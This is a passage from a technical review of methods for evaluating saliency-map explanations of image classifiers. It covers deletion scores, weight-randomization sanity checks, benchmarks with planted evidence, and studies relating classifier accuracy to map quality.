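Single-deletion and incremental-deletion tests also treat negative scores differently. A negative score marks pixels that lower the logit. Deleting a patch that scores −4 should therefore raise the logit, so the patch belongs at the bottom of the ranking in a single-deletion test. Taking absolute values moves it toward the top. This reduces the IDSDS of Integrated Gradients from 0.255 to 0.125 with the random baseline and from 0.196 to 0.111 with the zero baseline. Under incremental deletion, taking absolute values raises the score from 0.198 to 0.273 with the random baseline and from 0.162 to 0.264 with the zero baseline.

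Hesse and colleagues found that this is likely because incremental deletion normally computes the map once, on the intact image, and keeps using it after most of the image has been deleted. When they recomputed the map after every deletion, the raw scores of Integrated Gradients and input times gradient did best. They suggest that the sign of a score matters more for images close to the one the map was computed on, and its magnitude matters more for images further away. In IDSDS, however, raw scores do better only for the two versions of Integrated Gradients. Input times gradient does better with absolute values (0.103, against 0.070 with raw scores), and so do the versions with SmoothGrad.

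### What a single missing patch cannot show

IDSDS doesn't measure where the scores fall within a patch. At the usual input size of 224 × 224 pixels, each patch is 56 pixels wide, large enough to contain a whole face. At that resolution, a saliency method is unnecessary, because deleting the 16 patches one at a time takes only 17 runs of the network and would score a perfect 1 by construction. Saliency methods are useful mainly for finer detail, which IDSDS can't test.

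Deleting one patch at a time also misses the effects of combinations, as the single-pixel scores did in the toy network. Suppose a logit gains 3 if patch A or patch B is visible, and another 2 if patch C is visible. Deleting A alone or B alone changes nothing, and deleting C lowers the logit by 2. A map that scores only C would therefore match the single-patch results perfectly, even though deleting A and B together lowers the logit by 3. Hesse and colleagues accept this limit. They argue that every deletion test simplifies the network somehow, and that there is no single right amount of simplification.

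Two reasonable tests disagree on the same example. Sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when only the highlighted part is kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much the output falls when that part is removed. Highlighting A is better by the sufficiency test, since the output is 3 with A alone and 2 with C alone. Highlighting C is better by the comprehensiveness test, since removing C lowers the output by 2 and removing A does not change it. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that a third criterion, infidelity, can disagree with either.

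Some of the disagreement between published rankings may therefore not come from faulty fills or masks. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that deletion and insertion also don't measure whether a map distinguishes one class from a similar one. A map that covers a whole dog might score well on both tests without showing why the network answered "husky" rather than "malamute". Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test needs to be justified by what the explanation claims and what people will use it for. For example, a doctor needs a test of sufficiency to learn whether the lesions alone would have produced the network's diagnosis, and a test of comprehensiveness to learn whether the network would have given the same diagnosis without them.

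## Tests where the right answer is known in advance

The rankings from a deletion test depend on what researchers remove and what they put in its place. Researchers can avoid these choices by setting up cases where they know something about the correct map in advance. Some replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, which should change the map. Others plant the evidence for each class at known pixels, which a faithful map should highlight.

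### Randomizing the weights

A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a map that explains the network should change when the weights do. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps meet this requirement. They replaced the output layer's weights with random ones, then randomized each layer below it in turn, recomputing the map each time, until no trained weights were left. Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, took 17 such steps. In a variant, they randomized only one layer and kept the others. They measured how much a map had changed by the rank correlation between the old and new pixel scores, with and without their signs, and by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches.

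Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers had their weights randomized. In one example, guided backpropagation was applied to an X-ray using a network trained to estimate a child's bone age, then using the same network with entirely random weights, and the two maps looked virtually identical.

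Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. In their maps of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several steps of randomization. The correlation between absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the randomization began. Both methods multiply by the image, which produces the outline. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients, the products still looked like the images. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also attributed the similarity to this multiplication, and found that conclusions about images don't transfer directly to text.

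### A sensible map from a network that is guessing

For their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The network could succeed only by memorizing each image's label. It reached more than 95 percent accuracy on the training images and did no better than chance on new ones. The researchers then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

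The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation map of a handwritten 0 changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients also kept the shape of the digit, but many of the signs changed. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

The convolutional network trained on true labels classified 99.2 percent of new digits correctly. The expected figure for the one trained on shuffled labels is about 10 percent. A person looking at a map that neatly highlights the 0 can't tell which network produced it. Chaszczewicz (2023) takes this as a central reason to doubt such maps in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, since many methods gave sensible-looking explanations for a network that did no better than chance.

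However, these maps may still be faithful to the guessing network. To memorize the training images, the network had to use something in them, and they contain little except a handwritten digit's strokes on a black background. A faithful map could therefore highlight the digit, but that would not show that the network had learned which strokes make a 0.

### Why an untrained network produces edges

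Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, which marks sharp changes of brightness. Its output for a photograph looks strikingly like some saliency maps, although it involves no network. To see why, they analyzed a network with one convolutional filter $w$, a ReLU and a final sum over all positions:

$$l(x)=\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big)$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's output is zero or more, and 0 where it is negative. Away from the border of the image, the gradient for a 3 × 3 filter is

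$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}.$$

The gradient at a pixel depends on the pixel values only through $a$, the pattern of active units around that pixel. This pattern can change only where the image does. In a uniform region, all units are active or none are, so every pixel gets the same gradient.

A single row of pixels can show this. Suppose the filter's weights are arbitrary, and each unit computes twice the pixel on its right, minus its own pixel, minus half the pixel on its left. The row below is part of a longer one that continues with the same values on both sides.

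| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter output | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient is 0.5 everywhere except around the step from 3 to 1, although nobody trained the filter to find steps. This gradient is also the correct derivative of the network. A viewer can learn something about convolution and ReLUs in general from the edge in the map, but nothing about training. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks. They cite a separate proof that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image.

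### Disputes over the tests

The result for Integrated Gradients is mixed, but the method passes if the scores keep their signs. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) list the use of unsigned scores as one of several reasons why a method can fail even if it depends on the weights.

The choice of task is another. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that in a picture of a digit there is nothing else to highlight. If a random network responds to the digit at all, its map may resemble the correct map of the trained network, and the resemblance is no fault of the saliency method. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests. They correct for it by averaging over tasks $t$:

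$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

Here $S(x;M)$ is the map of image $x$ for network $M$, $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the random network. The original test uses only an ordinary task. Yona and Greenfeld added an artificial task, in which half of the digits were missing their bottom half and the network had to identify which ones. For intact digits, the guided backpropagation maps of this network differed clearly from those of a random network, so guided backpropagation passed the test.

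This refutes the strong claim that guided backpropagation maps never depend on the weights. But that result doesn't help someone with an ordinary photograph, because guided backpropagation still gave the same map for a trained and a random Inception v3. The task can't fully explain why those maps stayed the same, since plain gradient maps of the same photographs did change. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that the test gives no reason to prefer either method once both pass, and that it may be too weak to separate many methods.

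Binder and colleagues question whether a large change is even a good sign. One factor in SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of a patch in the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Suppose that both variances are 0.04 and $C_2$ is 0.0009, a usual value for scores between 0 and 1. If the covariance is 0.02, the factor is 0.51. For two patches of unrelated noise, it is 0.01. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore pass with almost the best possible result. In Adebayo and colleagues' own calibration, pairs of random maps had an SSIM below 0.001. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and this probably accounts for part of their success in the test.

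Randomizing layers also changes the network less than it appears to. If only the top layers are randomized, any part of the image that doesn't affect the lower layers' output still can't affect the network's output, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues proved that if the activations in one group are at least five times as large as those in another group of equal number, the weaker group has at most about a 6 percent chance of making the larger positive contribution to a randomized unit. Residual networks such as ResNet-34 also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one such layer, the 1,000 logits stayed strongly correlated with their old values, so a faithful map should have changed little.

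Binder and colleagues also found that the randomization test and deletion rank methods differently. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed plain gradients, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients, although they did worse in the randomization test. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring has its own problems, so this result doesn't prove that guided backpropagation is faithful. They recommend using randomization only to check whether the weights have any effect on a map, and never to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, because ranking methods by the randomization test rewards noise.

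### Repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test instead. Their Smooth MPRT (short for model parameter randomization test) starts from the bottom layer, so that no learned features remain underneath the random ones. It also averages each method's maps across 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did noticeably worse than before, and guided backpropagation hardly changed, as one would expect if noise had made the gradient methods look better than they were. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so most of the gap must have another cause.

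Their second version, Efficient MPRT, does without a similarity measure. It sorts a map's scores into bins, computes the entropy $\xi=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$ from the share $p_i$ of pixels in each bin, and reports the relative increase after all the weights have become random:

$$\hat q=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ is the map of the randomized network. If 90 percent of the pixels start in one bin and 10 percent in another, the entropy is 0.33. If randomization spreads them evenly over four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39, and the score is about 3.3. A method that always returns noise scores about zero, which is an improvement. However, the entropy does not depend on where the pixels are. If randomization moved the bright area from the dog to the sofa without changing the distribution of pixel values, the score would also be zero.

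Researchers have also applied the original tests to other kinds of network, including game-playing agents and, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), object detectors. Current work still uses the tests, but with more caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes the last three layers of VGG-16 as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and cites the objections of Binder and colleagues. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reinitializes ten randomly chosen layers, and separately shuffles the pixels of the test images to see whether the maps change. Only the layer test checks whether the maps depend on the network, since an edge detector would pass the pixel test because its output depends on the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a checklist for researchers, calls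 for at least one of the two original tests and a separate measure of faithfulness.

### Planting the evidence

To test whether a saliency map is correct, researchers have built images in which they know which pixels determine the class. Randomization can show that a map does not depend on the network, but not that the map is correct.

In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) made two sets of brain-shaped images with either no lesions or two small round ones. The backgrounds were slices from real MRI scans in one set and a cloudy artificial texture called Perlin noise in the other, and the lesions were identical in both. They trained a small convolutional network on each set and compared the maps of eight saliency methods with the true lesion positions in 200 images. In *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency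 Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Tjoa and Guan (2020) drew nine types of cartoon cell that differed in features such as a bar, a border color or the number of tails, and added a tenth class for images without a cell. They measured recall, the share of relevant pixels that a map marks correctly, and precision, the share of marked pixels that are correct.

| Images | Network | Accuracy | Agreement of the maps with the planted evidence |
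|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions on Perlin noise | Small VGG-style | 98.3% | Gradient relatively good; PatternNet better than on MRI |
| Lesions on MRI | Small VGG-style | 94.2% | Gradient relatively good; LRP better than on Perlin noise |
| Cells | ResNet-34 | 95.1% | Very low average recall |
| Cells | AlexNet | 98.0% | Highest recall, with the plain gradient |
| Cells | VGG | 98.6% | Recall slightly below AlexNet's |

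(PatternNet is a method that tries to separate the signal in a network's input from distracting variation.)

High accuracy didn't guarantee good maps. All eight methods in the lesion study explained the same network, so accuracy was constant, but their maps ranged from fairly sharp marks on the lesions to near copies of the background. Guided backpropagation was among the methods that mostly reproduced the background. Some methods, including the plain gradient, also marked lesions in healthy images, mainly on the MRI background. In the cell study, the most accurate network did not have the highest recall, but three networks are too few to establish a trend, and 98.0 and 98.6 percent are nearly the same. Tjoa and Guan suspected that deeper networks produce worse maps, but when they added one to eight convolutional layers to AlexNet, the expected decline didn't appear.

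Chaszczewicz warns that a method's success on a dataset with known answers may not carry over to a real one. The lesion study supports this on a small scale, since changing only the background changed which methods did well.

### The route the designer did not plan

A more basic objection is that the designer knows which pixels determine the label, but not which of them the network used. This can distort scores, as in Tjoa and Guan's test on images of cells. Their answer key marks the whole body of the cell as relevant and its distinguishing feature as even more relevant. Most of the methods highlighted only edges and left the body blank, which lowered their recall. But a network can recognize a red border from a few border pixels, so a faithful map may leave the body blank. Tjoa and Guan concede that their key rests on human judgment and that there may be no unique way to define it.

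One approach is to design a task where a network can reach high accuracy only by using a known part of the image. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to handwritten digits, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99 percent accuracy. Since the digit and the addition were unrelated, the first network must have used the added shape and the second must have used the digit. Maps from plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the correct object for each network. Yona and Greenfeld also paired photographs from two groups of classes, for example an espresso and a baboon, where only the first group determined the label. The maps again highlighted the correct half, but this network's accuracy was only about 77 percent, which it could have reached in other ways. Even 99 percent accuracy shows only which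 object the network used, not which pixels within it.

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, list every acceptable explanation for an answer. Their inputs are short rows of numbers rather than photographs, and each row is divided into four blocks. One block feeds an AND gate, one an OR gate, and one an XOR gate, which is true when exactly one of its inputs is positive. The fourth block has no effect on the label. A final gate combines the results. If the final gate is AND and the answer is "true", both inputs matter in the AND block and in the XOR block. In the OR block, one positive input is enough, so when both are positive there are two acceptable explanations, and a saliency map may match either.

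The smallest dataset has 256 possible inputs, so the researchers could generate them all. They focused on 233 networks, some convolutional and some transformers, that classified every held-out input correctly. Even in these networks, all 12 saliency methods sometimes scored a part of the input that was needed for the answer below a part from the irrelevant block. Redundancy can't justify the lower score, because the answer depended on the needed part.

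The result is still not quite conclusive, because perfect accuracy fixes only the class assigned to each input, while a saliency map usually explains a logit. A network can classify all 256 inputs correctly even if its logit rises slightly with an irrelevant number. A faithful map of the logit should then give that number a nonzero score, so some of the apparent failures may accurately show the logit's dependence on irrelevant numbers.

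*FunnyBirds* (2023) contains 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. Researchers can render the same bird without its beak, leaving no gray hole in the image, and record how the network's output changes. They can then check a saliency map against the network's own response instead of the designer's expectations. The paper uses parts rather than pixels because people think in concepts, which makes scores for parts easier to relate to human understanding. A test by parts can't show whether a map found the right pixels within the beak.

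### Captions as a second route

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed a test in which networks could classify a picture by either the object shown or a written caption, and then measured which one each network used. They collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. With no noise, the caption always named the class. With 30 percent noise, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption in 30 percent of the pictures. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level between 0 and 100 percent.

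A network trained without caption noise could learn to recognize the object, read the word, or do both, and its accuracy on captioned pictures would not reveal which. The researchers therefore tested all four networks on pictures without captions, where accuracy would stay high only if the network could rely on the object. Accuracy remained high for cabs at every level of training noise, but for cucumbers it rose with the noise. This suggests that the networks trained on reliable captions had depended on them more to identify cucumbers.

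Here task performance does provide information about what a network used, because the researchers measured it after removing one of the two cues available to the network. They used the results to check their own method, TCAV, which estimates how sensitive a logit is to a concept the user defines with example pictures. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely followed the accuracies.

They then tested whether people could get the same information from saliency maps. They recruited 50 online workers and used Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps from the networks with 0 and 100 percent noise. Each worker judged a single network in six tasks, one for every combination of class and saliency method. In each task, the worker saw four pictures with their maps, then used ten-point scales to rate how important the image and the caption were to the network, and a five-point scale to rate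 their own confidence.

Workers using the maps correctly identified the more important of the two 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or favored the wrong one. Whenever one saliency method led them to the right answer, the other did not. They were highly confident in about the same share of correct and incorrect answers, so their confidence did not indicate whether they were right.

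These figures don't separate unfaithful maps from faithful maps that workers misread. The answer key is also approximate, as Kim and colleagues say. High accuracy without captions shows that a network can classify images from the object alone, but it might still rely more on the caption when there is one. Workers who rated the caption as more important for the cab network with 0 percent noise may therefore have been right, although the key counted them wrong. The key is much more reliable at 100 percent noise, where captions were useless in training and the network probably learned to ignore them. Workers who saw that network's maps of cabs still rated the caption about as important as the cab.

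## Do more accurate classifiers have better saliency maps?

Tjoa and Guan compared only three networks on their cell pictures. Larger comparisons, of 7 to 84 networks, have conflicting results. One reports a strong positive correlation between accuracy and map quality, another finds that faithfulness falls as accuracy rises, and a third finds that the parts of an image that matter to the most accurate networks increasingly differ from those that matter to people. Some of the conflict disappears on a closer look at the numbers, and much of the rest arises because the studies defined a good map differently.

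### Seven networks, birds and trees

Jia, Frank and colleagues tested the intuition that a network tends to be accurate when it relies on reasonable evidence in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*. They trained seven convolutional networks on two sets of photographs. One set shows 200 kinds of bird, with a box marking each bird. The other has 534 photographs labeled by whether they contain kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer, and experts marked the trees' pixels.

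They scored each map by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a random pixel inside the annotation has a higher score than a random pixel outside it. If two pixels inside score 0.9 and 0.4 and two outside score 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A random map gets 0.5 on average. AUC needs no threshold, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

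The table gives their results for birds. GradientShap averages gradients at noisy points between a baseline and the image, and multiplies them by the difference between the image and the baseline. For BackPropagation, they cite the paper that introduced guided backpropagation. The last row was recalculated from the published figures.

| Network | Accuracy | Guided Grad-CAM | Gradient | GradientShap | BackPropagation |
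|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.495 | 0.508 | 0.507 | 0.622 | 0.521 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.614 | 0.678 | 0.643 | 0.644 | 0.676 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.705 | 0.622 | 0.681 | 0.644 | 0.657 |
| VGG-11 | 0.717 | 0.526 | 0.522 | 0.650 | 0.591 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.758 | 0.681 | 0.687 | 0.637 | 0.687 |
| DenseNet | 0.764 | 0.649 | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.710 |
| Inception v3 | 0.765 | 0.662 | 0.661 | 0.632 | 0.661 |
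| Correlation with accuracy | – | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Correlation without AlexNet | – | −0.03 | 0.13 | −0.52 | 0.15 |

Across both datasets, the correlations with accuracy ran from 0.52 to 0.79, which Jia and colleagues describe as strong. Seven networks are very few for such a claim, however. The usual test statistic for a correlation $r$ among $n$ networks is

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}},$$

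and with $n=7$ it must exceed 2.57 for significance at the 5 percent level, which requires a correlation of about 0.75. The highest bird correlation, 0.747 before rounding, gives 2.51 and just misses. Of the eight correlations with accuracy, only BackPropagation on the trees (0.787) passes. The correlations with loss do somewhat better, and four of those eight pass.

On the birds, the result also depends almost entirely on AlexNet, which is far less accurate than the other networks and has poor maps. Without it, the correlation between accuracy and map quality falls from 0.75 to 0.15 for BackPropagation, turns negative for GradientShap, and is close to zero for the other two methods. The correlation between loss and BackPropagation quality also shrinks, from −0.78 to −0.20. Including AlexNet is legitimate, but the bird data then support only the claim that one much weaker classifier had worse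 maps, not a general relationship. Among the other six networks, SqueezeNet has the lowest accuracy, yet its Guided Grad-CAM maps are practically as good as those of ResNet-50.

The correlations for the tree data change less without AlexNet, from between 0.67 and 0.79 to between 0.67 and 0.74. With six networks the significance threshold rises to 0.81, so none of these correlations is significant, but all are positive. The four methods explain the same networks, so their results are not independent. A bigger worry is that the test set has only 108 photographs. The best network (98.1 percent) classified just six more of them correctly than the worst (92.6 percent), so a different 108 could easily have changed the order of the networks.

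### Better maps as a network trains

Jia and colleagues also saved every network after each of 50 epochs and correlated accuracy with map quality across the 50 versions. All 56 correlations were positive, from 0.21 to 0.97 on the birds and from 0.36 to 0.80 on the trees.

Both quantities rise during training, and that alone would make them correlated, so these figures are less impressive than they look next to the ones across networks. Suppose a network's accuracy after five successive epochs is 20, 50, 65, 72 and 75 percent. The correlation between accuracy and the epoch number is 0.93, even though the epoch number doesn't measure explanation quality. Comparing the changes from one epoch to the next would remove most of the shared trend. The 50 versions of a network are also similar to one another, so they provide much less information than 50 separate networks would.

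Training seems likely to move the maps toward the birds, since there is little reason to expect a network that hasn't yet learned about birds to focus on them. There could still be no relation between accuracy and map quality among fully trained networks. Even within a single training run, the relation can depend on the measure of performance. In one odd case in the bird data, the quality of ResNet-18's plain gradient maps had a correlation of 0.21 with accuracy and −0.95 with loss.

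### Choosing a network by its maps

If good maps are a sign of a good network, they might help an engineer choose between candidates when there is little validation data. Jia and colleagues tried this on the trees, with 20 percent of the photographs for training, 10 percent for validation and 70 percent for testing. From the 50 saved versions of each network, they chose the one with the highest value of

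$$\text{score}(f)=\alpha\cdot\text{accuracy}(f)+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{map quality}(f)$$

on the validation photographs, using Guided Grad-CAM maps. The table shows the test accuracy of the chosen versions, in percent, averaged over ten random splits.

| Network | Accuracy only (α = 1) | Equal weights (α = 0.5) | Map quality only (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.18 | 82.06 | 79.95 |
| DenseNet | 82.42 | 82.09 | 81.37 |
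| Inception v3 | 82.20 | 82.23 | 76.87 |
| ResNet-18 | 82.72 | 82.99 | 83.08 |
| ResNet-50 | 83.43 | 83.68 | 82.64 |
| SqueezeNet | 82.01 | 81.92 | 77.28 |
| VGG-11 | 84.42 | 84.64 | 83.71 |
| Average | 82.63 | 82.80 | 80.70 |

They report that consulting the maps improved the choice for every network except SqueezeNet, by up to 0.9 percentage points. For each network, they took the best of ten values of α, judged on the test photographs, and compared it with a single value for accuracy alone. With α fixed at 0.5, the average gain is 0.18 points and two of the seven networks do worse.

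A small gain would not be surprising. The validation set has about 53 photographs, so many of the 50 versions must tie on accuracy, and almost any further information will help to break the ties. The validation loss would also break them and needs no annotations, so it is the natural alternative to compare against. Jia and colleagues also varied how many of the validation photographs had expert annotations. When they selected AlexNet versions by map quality alone, test accuracy was 82.3 percent with a tenth of the photographs (about five) annotated and 79.9 percent with all of them annotated. There is no obvious reason why more annotation would make the choice worse, so the difference may be due to chance. If chance can produce differences of two points in this experiment, it could easily produce the gains reported.

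### Faithfulness falls as accuracy rises

Hesse and colleagues asked a similar question about faithfulness, which they measured with IDSDS, their rank correlation between patch scores and logit drops. A change of calibration alone can't improve IDSDS. They plotted each network's best score from any saliency method against its ImageNet accuracy and found that the two were anticorrelated. BagNet-33 (68.4 percent accuracy) reached 0.797, while ResNet-50 (76.9 percent) reached 0.255. Scores on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the most accurate network at 82.7 percent, were lower than on ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues regard this as the first large-scale confirmation of an often-asserted trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

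ResNet comes in many versions, so they could also vary its design piece by piece. The accuracies below are those of the fine-tuned networks.

| Change | Accuracy (%) | Effect on IDSDS |
|---|---|---|
| From 18 to 50, 101 and 152 layers | 70.6, 76.9, 77.9, 78.8 | Falls with depth |
| ResNet-50 made wider | 76.9 to 78.5 | Falls for almost all methods |
| Batch normalization removed from ResNet-50 | 76.9 to 75.1 | Rises for all methods |
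| Remaining bias terms removed as well | 75.1 to 73.3 | Rises further for almost all methods |
| Map computed after the softmax | No change | Falls for almost all methods |

Extra depth lowered the score more than extra width did for the same gain in accuracy. The effects of depth, batch normalization, bias terms and the softmax also appeared in VGG networks.

The effect of bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums, has a fairly clear explanation. In a network that consists only of weighted sums and ReLUs, with no constants, doubling every input value doubles every logit. In general, $S(\alpha x)=\alpha S(x)$ for any positive $\alpha$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\alpha$ and setting $\alpha=1$ gives

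$$\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}=S(x),$$

so input times gradient divides the whole logit among the pixels. The gradient is also constant along the line from an all-zero image to the real one, and Integrated Gradients therefore gives the same scores. Once there are biases, part of the logit comes from constants that belong to no pixel. The saturating function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which defeats the plain gradient, depends on its two constants, and without constants a ReLU network with one input can't rise and then go flat. None of this guarantees that the patches end up in the right order, but it removes one way for the scores to go wrong.

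Batch normalization rescales the values in each channel to a standard range during training. At test time it multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another, so removing it also removes some bias terms. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the removal of these bias terms may explain the improvement, but leave open whether the normalization itself does harm.

The softmax result follows from the derivative of a probability:

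$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i}=p_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}-\sum_k p_k\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

If a pixel raises every logit equally, the expression in parentheses is zero, so a map of the probability leaves that pixel blank while a map of the logit highlights it. Both maps are correct for the quantity they explain. IDSDS compares maps with drops in the logit, so it was likely to favor maps of the logit. The practical advice is still sound for anyone who wants to explain a logit. The example also shows that the IDSDS score can change while the network, and therefore its accuracy, stays the same.

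The reason for the overall decline is less clear. Accurate networks may react less to a missing patch. After fine-tuning, blanking the most damaging patch lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points for ResNet-18, 21 for ResNet-152 and 18 for ViT-B/16. If the drops in the logit shrink in the same way, their ranking is harder for a map to match. BagNet-33 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it lost the least accuracy, 13 points, and had by far the highest score. But its small windows make it unusually easy to describe with one number per patch. Deeper networks probably combine evidence from distant patches more, and then no list of single scores can describe them well. Under either explanation, heatmaps from the more accurate networks are less reliable partly because the networks themselves are harder to summarize.

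The trend also has exceptions. The B-cos version of ResNet-50, one of the networks designed to be explainable, scored 0.314 and was only 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50. Most of the networks in the comparison are related to ResNet, so the points on the plot are not independent evidence of a general law.

### Four measures, four orders

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, applied nine saliency methods to 12 networks and scored the maps using deletion, insertion and two localization measures. The first localization measure is the pointing game, and the second checks whether the overlap between a box drawn around the bright part of the map and the annotated box is more than half of their combined area. To keep these two measures from being too easy, the researchers excluded images in which the object's box covers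 more than half of the image.

Five of the networks had ordinary training. Five others had the same architectures and adversarial training, in which the training images carry small alterations designed to fool the network. Two more were ResNet-50s trained by a method called AdvProp on a mixture of ordinary and altered images. The three kinds of ResNet-50 came out in a different order on each measure:

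| Training images for ResNet-50 | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence | Localization | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 0.89 | Worst | Middle |
| Ordinary and altered (AdvProp, one-step version) | 77.3 | 0.91 | Middle | Best |
| Altered only | 56.3 | 0.56 | Best | Worst |

The saliency maps of the least accurate version located objects best. Most of the advantage came from gradient-based methods, whose maps are much less speckled for adversarially trained networks. For Grad-CAM and removal-based methods, Nourelahi and colleagues found no significant difference in localization between adversarial and ordinary training.

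Across all 12 networks, accuracy correlated strongly with insertion scores but not with localization. Nourelahi and colleagues attributed the insertion result to confidence, the probability a network gives to its answer, rather than to better maps. A network's mean confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with its mean deletion score, where lower is better, and confidence also drove the insertion scores. Adversarially trained networks are less confident, so both of their curves are lower, and they always scored better on deletion and worse on insertion. The two tests' scores had a correlation of 0.86, so a map that looks good on one usually looks bad on the other. The calibration problem with deletion curves is large enough here to decide the comparison. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either test to compare networks whose confidence differs.

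No network was best on every criterion. DenseNet-161 had the highest accuracy among the ordinary networks, but ResNet-50 had the best average rank for its maps. AlexNet was worst at localization but best at deletion. As a compromise, they recommend the one-step AdvProp network in the table, which did best on the pointing game, box overlap and insertion taken together. It is also the most accurate of the 12 networks, so their data don't show that accuracy and good maps are incompatible.

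### Bigger networks and expert masks

Larger networks are often, but not always, more accurate. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* compares 11 networks from three families on lung X-rays and pet pictures, all with masks marking the relevant region. In 90 statistical tests of the effect of size, the largest network in a family scored best in 11, a smaller one matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference. Most of the significant differences were tiny.

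One of the paper's measures, relevance rank accuracy, is the share of the K top-scoring pixels that fall inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. As a baseline, a random map should score about the fraction of the image that the mask covers. In the table, the classifiers' own AUC is the probability that a random positive image gets a higher score than a random negative one.

| Dataset | Classifier AUC | Expected from a random map | Range of map scores |
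|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.98–1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20–0.38 |
| Pets | 0.85–1.00 | 0.30 | 0.29–0.46 |
| Collapsed-lung X-rays | 0.77–0.87 | 0.01 | 0.01–0.03 |

Some nearly perfect classifiers had saliency maps little better than random. The paper suggests that the networks classifying collapsed-lung X-rays may rely on cues outside the marked area. It also notes that the masks for these X-rays cover only 1.4 percent of the image, so a map slightly off target scores close to zero. The results can't distinguish between these explanations.

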